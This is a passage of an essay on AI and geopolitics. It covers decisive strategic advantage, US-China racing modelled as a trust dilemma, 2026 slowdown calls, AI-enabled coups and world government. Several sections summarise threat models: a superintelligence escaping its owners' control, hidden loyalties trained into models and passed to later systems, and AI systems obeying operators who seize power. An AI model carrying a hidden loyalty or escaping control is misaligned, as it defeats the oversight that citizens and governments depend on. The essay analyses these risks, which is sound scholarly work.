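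The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) lists pressure to spend more on defence among the causes of the cuts, along with strained budgets and a wish to put domestic priorities first. It projects that aid will fall by a further 6.9 percent in 2026. Sixteen donors plan cuts totalling 12 billion dollars, while seventeen, fourteen of them in the European Union, plan increases totalling only 0.7 billion. If every donor kept giving the same share of its income, aid would rise by 1.4 percent. Aid has fallen three years in a row only once before, from 1992 to 1995, when the danger from Moscow had just disappeared, whereas now that danger is growing.

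What counts as aid has also changed. In 2025 these donors and EU institutions gave Ukraine 44.9 billion dollars, more than the 29.2 billion they gave all of sub-Saharan Africa. Many Europeans think that they owe Ukraine this help and that its army is protecting them. By Kaufmann and Pape's definition, aid that makes the donor more secure is not costly moral action, even if the donor would have given some of it out of conscience.

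## A state with a decisive lead in AI

Britain had the dominant navy in the nineteenth century but backed down when the United States objected to its searches of ships, and the United States did not intervene against Russia in Chechnya. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the first project to build a machine far more intelligent than any human might never have to back down. He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination.

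A country would probably have to pass through two dangerous stages before it could use a decisive lead freely. It would first race other countries to build the technology, and then hold a lead they might still close. The realist argument applies in full to both stages. Only a third stage, in which no rival could catch up or strike back, would give it the freedom that Waltz attributed to states whose survival is assured.

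### How AI could give one state a decisive lead

Bostrom's argument depends on how fast AI improves. Once AI systems do the research that improves AI systems, each generation may arrive faster than the last. If AI goes from human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, a project with a lead of a few months will finish before the next one starts. Its owners could then put the equivalent of millions of brilliant engineers and hackers to work on weapons while everyone else still relied on people. If the change takes decades, several countries will go through it at about the same time and none will get far ahead.

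Some evidence suggests that AI has begun to speed up its own development. In November 2026 the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research estimated that Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Its researchers thought that much of the increase came from AI's help. But faster progress at one company is still far from giving a state the power to conquer the world.

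Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that artificial superintelligence, a system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give the first country to have it a decisive military advantage only under two conditions. It would have to improve that country's forces suddenly, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement. It would also have to stop nuclear-armed rivals from retaliating.

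The second condition is very demanding. Suppose a rival has 600 warheads, roughly China's arsenal in 2025. If a surprise attack destroyed 95 percent of them and missile defences stopped 90 percent of the rest (both percentages are invented), three warheads would still get through. To expect fewer than one, the attacker would have to stop more than 599 of the 600, in an operation it could never rehearse. Katzke and Futerman note that the United States might win an all-out war with China but is not willing to risk even one major city to do it.

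AI might still weaken nuclear deterrence by finding the submarines that carry many of the missiles. In *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and two others at OpenAI imagine that from 2030 AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast. By 2040 it would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate, before the last of twelve new American missile submarines had gone on its first patrol. They report early promise in the search for better superconductors, which could make very sensitive detectors practical, but no confirmed breakthrough. The country with the submarines could use AI too. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist argued that AI may help people deceive sensors with decoys and false signals as much as it helps others see through them.

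Faster thinking also has limited value in battle. An AI commander might plan an invasion in seconds, but the ships would still need days to cross the ocean, and factories would need months to replace the missiles used. Computer attacks are an exception, since they need no ships. Armed forces also absorb new tools slowly. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that a feast is no use to a man whose jaw is wired shut. The advantage from better planning might also grow in jumps, because a side that can see a few moves further ahead can set traps that the other side cannot detect.

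The last reason for doubt is that technology spreads. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies such as electricity change armies gradually, as whole economies learn to use them, so a country can keep up without inventing them. Spying can also shorten the gap, as it did when Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project. A thief who copied the numbers that make up a trained AI model would have the model itself.

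Given these doubts, being first in AI is unlikely to be enough to give a state a decisive lead. The doubts are weaker for a country that stayed ahead for many years, or whose AI found a way around nuclear weapons that nobody has thought of. A government could start worrying about these possibilities without being sure of them.

### The race as a security dilemma

Some Americans argue that their country must build superintelligence before China does. Their argument assumes that the first owner would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept these premises for the sake of discussion, and argue that if they are true, racing is extremely dangerous for three reasons.

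The first danger is war. If American superintelligence would leave China defenceless, China has reason to attack the data centres and chip factories while it still can, perhaps with sabotage or conventional missiles in the hope of keeping the war limited. China might not attack if it did not understand what was coming, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could try to work in secret, but enormous data centres are hard to hide. China might also not attack because it expected to win the race itself, but then the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

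The second danger is that the winner loses control of the system it builds. A system able to defeat the armies of the great powers would also be able to defeat its owner's. Only a very rapid jump in ability would give anyone a decisive advantage, and such a jump would leave the least time to work out how to control the system. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely such a loss of control is. Their third danger is that a system strong enough to overpower other states would make whoever controlled it stronger than the rest of their own government, so a race to defend democracy could end democracy in the winning state.

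They model the choice as a trust dilemma, like the arming game in the first section. In their illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The pairs in their table match this description only if the column player's payoff comes first.) A government should therefore hold back if it thinks the other is more than one ninth likely to do the same, whereas the threshold in the arming game was two thirds. An agreement would need only modest inspection to raise confidence above one ninth.

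The threshold is low because the value of winning in the model is low. If a government valued winning by racing alone at 9, it would hold back only if it was more than half sure that the other would too. If it valued winning at more than 10, it would always race. People who disagree about whether to race therefore disagree largely about how likely the winner is to avoid war, keep control and remain a decent country. Someone who thinks all three are likely will not find the model persuasive.

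Katzke and Futerman admit that a frightened government could race even if it believed the risk was high. In their example, American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own system and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. They consider the two outcomes equally bad, so they go ahead. An agreement would change their minds only if it convinced them that the chance of China building one was below 10 percent.

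Two features of the industry make such an agreement harder than the model suggests. Katzke and Futerman expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary civilian AI, but the companies closest to the frontier sell general-purpose models to businesses and may reach superintelligence by improving those products. AI also has many uses outside the military, so, as Pruet and colleagues point out, a leading country would want to keep its lead even if it had no security worries. In a pure trust dilemma, by contrast, no country wants to race if its partner holds back.

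Pruet and colleagues also compare gradual and abrupt improvements in AI. If the benefits come gradually, the country that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting. If they come abruptly, it may prefer war now to being helpless later. That choice depends on what its leaders expect, so they could start a war because they falsely believe a rival is about to gain a decisive lead.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

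In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. In a follow-up published on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic would delay the start of training for its latest model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and for longer if safety work did not progress (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. WPXI reported that he also asked for laws that would require independent testing and block the training or release of models above certain levels of ability unless safety had improved to match.

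Amodei rejected a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He called six weeks substantial, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. This is the security argument applied to a company, whose short lead limits how cautious it can be. Amodei's company also has commercial reasons to stay ahead. It sold shares to the public for 81 billion dollars eleven days before the essay appeared.

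In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic was still racing. Amodei hopes that competitors will adopt his company's good practices because they want the same employees and customers. Mowshowitz agrees that this sometimes happens, but thinks that a company in front also leads others to race faster, and that its best practices are still woefully inadequate.

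After hosting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at the White House in September, President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI, which he calls super intelligence. He also called it almost completely good, with some bad elements that needed careful management (Anews, *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026).

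The two governments have nevertheless started to talk. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a new dialogue would meet by November. Both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), also promise a channel for reporting incidents, though the Chinese statement uses the term AI rather than super intelligence. Before the Shenzhen summit, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). On 20 November, Bessent told reporters that Trump and Xi had since agreed that a human should always take part in decisions to launch major military operations.

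None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Four days earlier, his government had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries' data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the presidents holding hands and briefly hugging while the disputes over chips continued. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

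The new channel helps with the trust dilemma by making each side a little less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. But it gives neither side much reason to think the other will hold back, because neither has said that it will. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making chips, and Amodei thinks it is months behind in making models. If both are right, the United States has only a short lead in models, the part of the technology that matters most from week to week.

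### A lead that may not last

An example with invented numbers shows how long even an extraordinary advantage could take to make a country safe. Two countries start with equal economies. AI lets the leader double its output every year, while its rival's output grows by 50 percent a year. Both rates are far higher than any in history. Even China's long boom averaged only about 10 percent. The rival spends 10 percent of its output on arms, and the leader matches that spending.

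| Years after parity | Leader's output | Rival's output | Leader's output as a multiple of the rival's | Share of output the leader needs to match the rival's arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 2 | 4 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 5.6% |
| 4 | 16 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 3.2% |
| 6 | 64 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 1.8% |
| 8 | 256 | 25.6 | 10.0 | 1.0% |

The leader needs about eight years to produce ten times as much as its rival. For most of that time the rival remains a serious military power, and its economy grows so fast that in the eighth year it can spend 26 times as much on arms as it did at the start. Even with ten times the output, the leader is not safe from nuclear weapons. In 2003 the American economy was hundreds of times the size of North Korea's, but North Korea could still deter an invasion.

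The result depends on the difference between the growth rates, which lasts only while the rival cannot copy the technology. If the rival copies it after two years and then also doubles its output every year, the leader stays 1.8 times as rich as the rival. With a one-year delay, about the longest that Amodei says Chinese laboratories usually lag, the leader would stay a third richer. An economic lead therefore becomes decisive only if the leader can stop others from copying the technology.

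A government in this position would be at least as nervous as the US government was during its atomic monopoly. It would know that a theft or a discovery could end its lead at any time, and that its rival might attack before the gap grew too wide to close. Moral projects would have to compete with defence for money and attention, and leaders could honestly say that protecting the lead had to come first.

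To get beyond this stage, the leader would have to act against its rival, for example by sabotaging its data centres, threatening war unless it accepted inspection, or disarming it by force. Amodei has written of democracies using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991". Katzke and Futerman quote these phrases as the kind of talk that would alarm Beijing and Moscow. A country could therefore be completely safe only by removing everyone else's ability to resist it. Those people would have a moral claim too, and they might reasonably prefer to remain independent of even a well-meaning hegemon.

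Bostrom doubted that a human government would always take this last step. Its officials might disagree, doubt that the lead was real, or decide that failure would be too damaging. He expected an AI pursuing its own goals to be less restrained. Officials' caution might stop a government from conquering the world, but it could also keep the government from ever feeling safe.

### What would fill the freed room

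Suppose a state does secure its lead, by luck, persuasion or force. In the illustration, its defence spending falls from 10 percent of output to 1 percent, and to almost nothing once its rival has disarmed. The first fall alone frees 9 percent of output, about five times what Kaufmann and Pape estimated that Britain gave up to end the slave trade. The United States also had money to spare after 1991, but it halved the share of its income that it gave in foreign aid.

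What the leader would do with the freed money depends on what the people in charge want. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill distinguish two ways of wanting to do good, which philosophers call *de re* and *de dicto*. Alice may want to help the poor and believe that this is the best thing she can do, but she would keep doing it even if she learned that something else was better. Her desire is *de re*, because she wants a particular thing that happens to be good. If her desire were *de dicto*, she would want to do whatever is best, and would help the poor only because she thought that was best. She would then change course if she learned that she was wrong, and she would have a reason to find out.

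People who want particular good things can achieve a great deal without a general theory of the good, as the British Dissenters did when they helped end the slave trade. But the Dissenters' commitment to abolition gave them no reason to examine their plans for the people it freed. A state with a decisive lead in AI would face many questions that nobody has campaigned on yet, such as how to treat digital minds, if any AI systems turn out to have interests. Good answers would depend on its rulers wanting to know whether they were wrong.

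Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power would, in reasonably good conditions, come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to act on it. They found that a surprising number of people who read their drafts expected this, and thought that even a global dictatorship would have a good chance of making the future mostly as good as it could be. On this view, a dictator who was safe and well advised would work out what matters and pursue it.

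They give several reasons to doubt this. People in very different cultures now agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these things are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of them, people may disagree about what to use them for. People also have reasons to conform, because they lose friends and trading partners if their moral views are odd. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, after its president reported a revelation. A ruler without rivals would feel much less such pressure.

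Today's agreement may also reflect how little moral thinking anyone has done. Two people who walk in any direction from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, but may be far apart after a hundred miles. With AI's help, some rulers could think for the equivalent of thousands of years, and small initial differences might become very large.

Past moral progress is weak evidence that progress would continue. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that many groups won better treatment by speaking up, striking and organising. Chickens cannot do this, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Engineers could design digital minds that never complained. Leon-Ablan estimates that slave revolts in the Caribbean changed dozens of votes in Parliament, but nobody could hope to revolt successfully against a state with a decisive lead in AI, so people too might lose the means to press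 their claims.

They also think the nature of morality gives little reason for hope. If there are objective moral truths, most people would probably find them strange, and people might learn them without wanting to act on them, just as many think they ought to give more to charity but don't. If there are no such truths, nothing leads people with different starting points to the same answer, however long they reflect. Someone who believes that good arguments generally persuade people, even the powerful, will find this dilemma less troubling.

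A dictator is less likely to act morally than a larger group sharing power, because he must happen to hold the right view himself. Suppose, to use a made-up figure, that one person in a thousand would reach the right view and act on it. A single ruler picked at random has a 0.1 percent chance of being that person. If a thousand people picked at random share power, the chance that at least one of them would do so is about 63 percent. Moorhouse and MacAskill place more hope in bargaining between people with different values than in everyone agreeing. Men who seize power are not a random sample, and they are probably less interested than most people in learning that they are wrong.

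This argument sets a very high standard, because Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether humanity will reach one of the narrow range of futures that they think would achieve most of the possible value. A state could fall far short of this and still cure diseases, feed everyone and leave its neighbours in peace. Their doubts are mainly about new moral questions and very distant goals, and less about whether a safe and rich country would do any good.

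### Who would decide

In a country with a decisive lead in AI, the public might not get to decide how that lead is used. Katzke and Futerman argue that the company, project leader or security officials who controlled a superintelligence would have the same advantage over the rest of their country that the country had over its rivals. A race would make this worse because the work would be done quickly and in secret.

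Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Throughout history, people trying to seize power have needed many others to help them, and those others could refuse. When Communist hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was resisting, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers, police and officials would remove the risk of refusal if they obeyed their operators.

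Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace people loyal to the law with AI systems loyal to him. Somebody with access to a model during training could give it a hidden loyalty, which it might pass on to later systems it helped to build. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a takeover. They suggest remedies including training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, looking for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems so that none can surprise the others. Katzke and Futerman also want an AI that would refuse some of its operators' orders, as soldiers should refuse illegal ones, though they doubt that a state in a hurry would design it well.

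Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, so the argument rests on extrapolation. AI systems still make mistakes that human staff would notice, and armies keep many people in the chain of command. The promise that Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen would help a little if both governments kept it, because every major operation would then need at least one person who could refuse. But the rule gives no protection if the person giving the order is also the human in the loop.

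Even if nobody seized power, rulers might stop needing their people. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this the "intelligence curse" in a 2025 essay series of that name, and compare it to the curse that some economists see in oil. A government that lives on oil needs only a few engineers and some guards, while one that lives on taxes needs educated and healthy workers and has to listen to them. If AI did most of the work, governments and companies would get their income from data centres and would have little reason to invest in ordinary people. This goes a step further than Hui's account of China, where the First Emperor still needed his subjects' labour and gave some of them tax relief for that reason.

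The evidence from oil is mixed. In 2001 Michael Ross found that countries that depended on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for their wealth and other differences. Ten years later Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that becoming more dependent on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took control of their oil from foreign companies. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it became one of the world's most generous aid donors. On that evidence, a country that was democratic when it gained its lead in AI would be more likely to stay democratic than a dictatorship would be to reform.

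Pensioners also suggest that the loss of bargaining power is not automatic. They supply little labour and no soldiers, yet rich democracies spend more on them than on almost anyone else, because they vote in large numbers. Their power lasts as long as governments count the votes and obey the result. Governments ultimately do so because officials, judges and soldiers would not go along with a president who ignored an election. If AI systems replaced those people too, whether governments respected elections would depend on how someone had trained the systems.

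### Abundance and better advice

Optimists reply that a state this rich could help others with a tiny share of its output. In the illustration, the leader's output is 256 times as large after eight years. A programme that cost 1 percent of its output at the start, about what the most generous countries give in aid, would then cost about 0.004 percent. Moorhouse and MacAskill take a version of this argument seriously. People tire of spending on themselves, since a tenth house adds less than the first, but someone who wants to help others can keep doing so for as long as others need help. Even people with only a weak wish to do good might therefore end up spending most of a very large fortune on it.

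Some facts count against the idea that overwhelming power would free a state to act morally. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, around 6 percent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 percent return. Within rich countries, the wealthy may even give a smaller share of their income than others do. Some selfish wishes also have no limit. A ruler may want more monuments than his predecessor had, or thousands of years of pleasure for himself and copies of himself. And people who want to spend without limit on a cause may have chosen the wrong cause.

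The argument from abundance is still strong for cheap and uncontroversial help. A government that would not spend 0.2 percent of its income on the poor might well spend 0.004 percent. PEPFAR shows how many lives a small share of a rich country's income can save. The argument is weaker when people ask the state to limit its power. Foreigners might ask it to leave them independent, and its own citizens might ask for the right to remove their government. Growth does not make either request easier to grant, and may even make both harder, because the government has more to lose.

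Optimists also reply that AI could give the state better advice. Bostrom suggested that people may have made so little progress in philosophy because human brains are badly suited to it, and that AI might be better at it. Many moral disagreements also depend on facts. Two people may disagree about a war because they expect different numbers of deaths, and an AI adviser with a good forecasting record could settle that. It could also point out contradictions in its clients' views that they would want to correct.

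Moorhouse and MacAskill expect AI to improve moral reasoning a great deal, but they doubt that rulers will want to hear the results. Politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask these advisers how to carry out their plans but rarely whether to pursue them. An argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may not persuade him now. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the difficulty to that of explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

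The history of American power after 1991 suggests where AI advice would help. An accurate and trusted adviser might have prevented the invasion of Iraq, since American leaders misjudged both the threat and the cost. It would probably have helped less in Rwanda. An honest adviser would have called the killings genocide, a word American officials were avoiding, and those officials could have stopped consulting it.

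## A world with no rival states

A country with a decisive lead in AI would still share the world with other governments, but some thinkers have proposed or predicted a world with no rival governments. Nick Bostrom calls this a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top and no rival able to challenge it. The agency could be a democratic world republic, a dictator, an AI system, or even a set of global rules with effective means of enforcement. A singleton would end anarchy in the realists' sense. Its rulers could not cite the risk of attack by a neighbour, which realists have long offered as an excuse for neglecting justice abroad.

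### Kant's fear of a universal monarchy

Soon after 1300, Dante argued that a ruler of the whole world would be just. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) quotes his reasoning that a monarch who owned everything "would not desire to possess anything further" and would keep lesser kings content within their borders. This is a very old version of the hopeful prediction about overwhelming power, and it assumes that enough territory will satisfy greed. The example of the First Emperor of China counts against that assumption, because he sent armies south after he had beaten his last rival.

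Later philosophers doubted that anyone needed a world ruler or could safely create one. Thomas Hobbes thought people needed a sovereign to escape the misery of living without government. He didn't think states needed one, because a state at odds with its neighbours can still protect its subjects' work. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed a permanent congress of Europe's princes that would settle their disputes and jointly attack any prince who defied it. Jean-Jacques Rousseau found the plan perfectly rational but expected the princes to refuse. He thought only a revolution could create the congress, and that the revolution might do more harm in a moment than the congress could prevent for ages.

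Immanuel Kant made the most famous objection to a world under a single power in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He preferred a federation of independent republics that had given up war with one another to a single power that had overrun the rest. He argued that laws lose their force as a government extends its reach, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. Kant still regarded a world republic of free and equal citizens as the ideal, but settled for a federation because he thought the ideal could not be realised in present conditions. His objection applies most directly to unification by conquest, which is how a country with a decisive lead in AI would probably unite the world.

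Kant feared that a world government would be despotic and also too weak to enforce its laws over long distances. The second worry was reasonable in 1795, when a letter from London took months to reach Calcutta. Better technology has since reduced it, and AI systems that applied the same law everywhere at once would reduce it further. But distance also protected people from bad laws, so the same technology makes despotism a more serious danger.

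Kenneth Waltz thought that the prospect of a world government would lead states to prepare for a world civil war over who would control it. In the 1950s, the political philosopher Leo Strauss argued that the victims of earlier tyrants could flee to another country, but nobody could escape a universal tyrant. Strauss was worried about philosophers, but if Victoria Hui is right about ancient China, peasants also need another country to flee to.

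### Wendt's forecast

Wendt, who had argued in 1992 that anarchy is what states make of it, predicted in *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003) that states would eventually form a world state. By this he meant a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. Countries could keep their own armies, laws and cultures, but they could no longer decide whom to fight. He guessed that this would take one or two centuries.

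Two forces drive Wendt's argument. Competition under anarchy makes weapons more destructive, so war becomes steadily more costly. People also want recognition, which means that others accept them as persons whose rights they must respect. Groups want it as well, and people will risk their lives for it. Following the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, Wendt argued that one-sided recognition cannot last. Those who are denied it resist, and a master gets little satisfaction from the respect of a slave whom he does not respect himself. Wendt described five stages:

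1. In a system of states, each government treats the others as enemies without rights.
2. In a society of states, governments recognise each other's sovereignty but still fight limited wars.
3. In a world society, states settle their disputes peacefully, but none has a duty to help a victim of attack.
4. Under collective security, states defend one another, but each may leave and rearm.
5. In a world state, a common authority can enforce everyone's recognition.

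Each stage before the last has a weakness that pushes states onward. Limited wars kill people who want to live. A peaceful world society cannot stop a state that turns aggressive, and members of a collective security system keep the right to change their minds about whom they may kill. Wendt allows for setbacks, but argues that if the Axis powers had conquered the world in the 1940s, they would have had to recognise the peoples they conquered as equals or face revolts that broke up their empire.

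Shannon (2005) objected in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* that very little besides death is beyond human free will. Constructivists hold that people make and remake their institutions, so for them a world state can be possible but never inevitable. Wendt replied in the same issue. His original article had already conceded that people choose how they reach a world state and may move away from it for a time, but not that they could permanently settle on anything else.

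The great powers are harder for the theory to explain, because they have the least to gain from giving up their sovereignty. Wendt answered that weak states and armed groups would acquire ever more destructive weapons, and that smaller countries could federate into new great powers, until even the United States preferred a common law. His answer depends on the weak being able to hurt the strong. A country whose AI could stop missiles and suppress revolts might refuse to recognize everyone else for a very long time.

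Wendt (2015) added a moral argument in a later lecture, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*. If American soldiers killed hundreds of bystanders while clearing gangs out of a neighbourhood in Cleveland, somebody would have to answer for it, but Iraqis whose relatives died in the 2003 invasion had nobody to appeal to. Wendt argued that anyone who believes all people have the same basic rights should find this difference hard to defend, so a world of sovereign liberal democracies would contradict its own principles.

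Wendt also cited an estimate that the number of independent political units has fallen from about 600,000 around five thousand years ago to fewer than 200 today. The number has risen since 1945, and he counted this as evidence too, because colonised peoples were winning recognition and could now join a larger union freely. That may be true, but a theory is hard to test if both a fall and a rise count as evidence for it.

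### Restraint without a ruler

Daniel Deudney agrees with Wendt that modern weapons have made separate states unsafe. He compares states before nuclear weapons to billiard balls and states since then to eggs, whose shells a determined attacker can easily break. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he argued that people need protection both from outsiders under anarchy and from their own government under hierarchy. He therefore proposes mutual restraint rather than a world ruler, with several centres of power binding one another and none commanding the rest.

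Deudney's main example is the American union between 1787 and 1861. The states kept their militias, the federal army was tiny, and the branches of government checked one another. The states did not prepare for war with one another, as European governments did, or obey a single sovereign. For the nuclear age, Deudney favours arms control that keeps weapons out of ready use, so that no government can start a war at short notice. His approach avoids much of the danger that Waltz and Strauss feared, because there is no supreme office to fight over or flee from. But the American union broke down in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. The states could not settle the future of slavery, and they had no higher authority to impose a settlement.

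### Why states cannot bind themselves

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments fight. War destroys lives and wealth, so there should almost always be a settlement that both sides prefer to war. He argued that governments fail to settle mainly because they hide or exaggerate their strength, and so cannot find such a settlement, or because they cannot trust each other to keep it. In 2006 Robert Powell argued that the second problem, which he called the commitment problem, is especially severe when the balance of power is shifting quickly.

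Suppose, with invented numbers, that countries A and B dispute an oil field that will yield 100 in each of the next two decades. A is stronger today and would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war. The winner would keep the field for both decades, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. On average, war is worth 130 to A (70 percent of 200, minus 10) and 50 to B. If they instead shared the oil 70 to 30 in both decades, A would get 140 and B 60.

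B's economy is growing quickly, though, and in the second decade B would have a 90 percent chance of winning a war. It could then expect 80 from fighting over that decade's oil, so it would not accept less, whatever it had promised, and A would get at most 20.

| Outcome | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 130 | 50 |
| The 70–30 deal, if both keep it | 140 | 60 |
| The most A can get if B cannot bind itself | 120 | 80 |

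In the last row, B tries to buy peace by giving A all the oil in the first decade, but this is not enough and A attacks, even though neither country is greedy for more than the deal offers. B is worse off because it cannot bind itself to keep its word. The outcome depends on the size of the shift in power. If B's chance of winning rose only to 50 percent, A could get as much as 160 without a war and would have no reason to fight.

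Now suppose an enforcer could impose a penalty of more than 70 on B for breaking the deal. B could gain at most 70 by breaking it, since it would take all 100 instead of its agreed 30. Both countries would therefore sign, and B would have reason to welcome the threat against itself. Courts enforce contracts between people in the same way. The American states created a federal enforcer above themselves, but no institution has ever had enough power and enough of its members' trust to enforce deals between rival great powers.

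### An AI as enforcer

Some people who study advanced AI speculate that it could become that enforcer. An institution run by people can change its leaders or policies, whereas an AI system that controlled weapons might come with strong guarantees that it would follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely. Rival governments could have their AI systems negotiate the rules, inspect each other's internal workings, and jointly train a successor to enforce the result. Moorhouse and MacAskill, in their Forethought essay, also expect that superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible.

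Governments could reach agreements without sharing any goals. If A and B both wanted the whole oil field, and one had a 70 percent chance of winning a war over it, they could draw lots at the same odds and avoid the damage of fighting. They might start with a narrow treaty, such as one on monitoring data centres, and each treaty that held would make the next easier to trust. Eventually, on this view, everyone would prefer to give up armed force for good rather than leave the balance of power open to future challenges, and a singleton would form without conquest.

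AI could shift the balance of power faster than anything in history, and a rapid shift can lead a state to attack before governments reach a settlement. Whether they settle first depends on whether AI improves their ability to make binding deals before it gives one of them a reason to strike. Nobody has good evidence on which will come first.

Verification is another obstacle. Engineers cannot yet predict how an AI model will behave in every situation by examining the numbers that make it up, and one side might hide a loyalty to itself in a jointly trained system. Any tool for finding such a loyalty would also need checking. Supporters are right that governments need only enough certainty to prefer a deal to war, but inspection thorough enough to reassure one side can frighten the other, as it did with the Baruch Plan. AI inspectors would help if they could confirm that a country was complying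 without learning its other secrets.

A deal that prevents war between the powerful may be terrible for everyone else. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland without fighting one another, so the deal worked for them. If AI systems obeyed political leaders personally, the rulers of two great powers could divide the world in the same way, and take from their own citizens as well as from foreigners. Their deal would be permanent if a machine enforced it perfectly.

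Even a fair-minded settlement would favour those who were powerful when it was made. In 1787 the small American states insisted that every state have the same number of senators, and the Constitution still says that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. California now has more than sixty times as many people as Wyoming, but each has two senators. The drafters also barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. That clause expired, and a later generation abolished slavery by amending the Constitution after the Civil War. People who objected to a settlement enforced by AI could change its terms only if those who made the settlement had allowed for changes.

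### Reason of state without foreign states

The people running a world government would still want it to survive, even with no foreign states left. Reason of state, as Meinecke described it, does not require a foreign enemy. In 1861, facing a rebellion by Americans, Abraham Lincoln suspended the right of prisoners to challenge their detention in court, and asked Congress whether he should have let the government go to pieces rather than break a single law. Many rulers have made the same argument with less justification, because they easily confuse the state's survival with their own survival in office.

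Secession would test a world government severely. Nigeria fought from 1967 to 1970 to keep the breakaway region of Biafra, and its blockade helped to starve perhaps a million people or more. Other governments have let territory go peacefully, as Sweden did with Norway in 1905, but Sweden lost only a partner and remained one state among many. If a single province left a world state and armed itself, anarchy would return, with its arms races and fears. The rulers of a world state could therefore say, more truthfully than any king, that everyone's safety depended on holding it together. Wendt admits that force could not hold a world state together forever if its members felt denied recognition. He also says that a world state would treat violent disruption as crime rather than politics, which would give the government a large say in who counts as a criminal.

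Wendt considers whether a world state would need an outsider to define itself against, as nations do. He suggests that its own violent past could serve as that outsider, as the Nazi past does for modern Germany. Sallust would probably have doubted this, since he thought Romans behaved well because they feared an existing enemy, and the memory of past wars did not stop their civil wars.

Settling space could bring rivals back, since Kant's remark that laws weaken with distance would apply to distant colonies too. The nearest star beyond the sun is about 4.2 light years away. If a colony there declared independence, the news would take 4.2 years to reach Earth, and a fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need another 42 years to arrive, so the colony would have about 46 years to prepare. Deudney warned in *Dark Skies* (2020) that even settlements within the solar system could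 become hostile to Earth and turn asteroids into weapons. A world government that took this seriously might forbid settlement altogether, which would give up a great deal for the sake of security, or send enforcers along with the settlers, which would require machines that stayed loyal for decades without orders.

### Buying a better world

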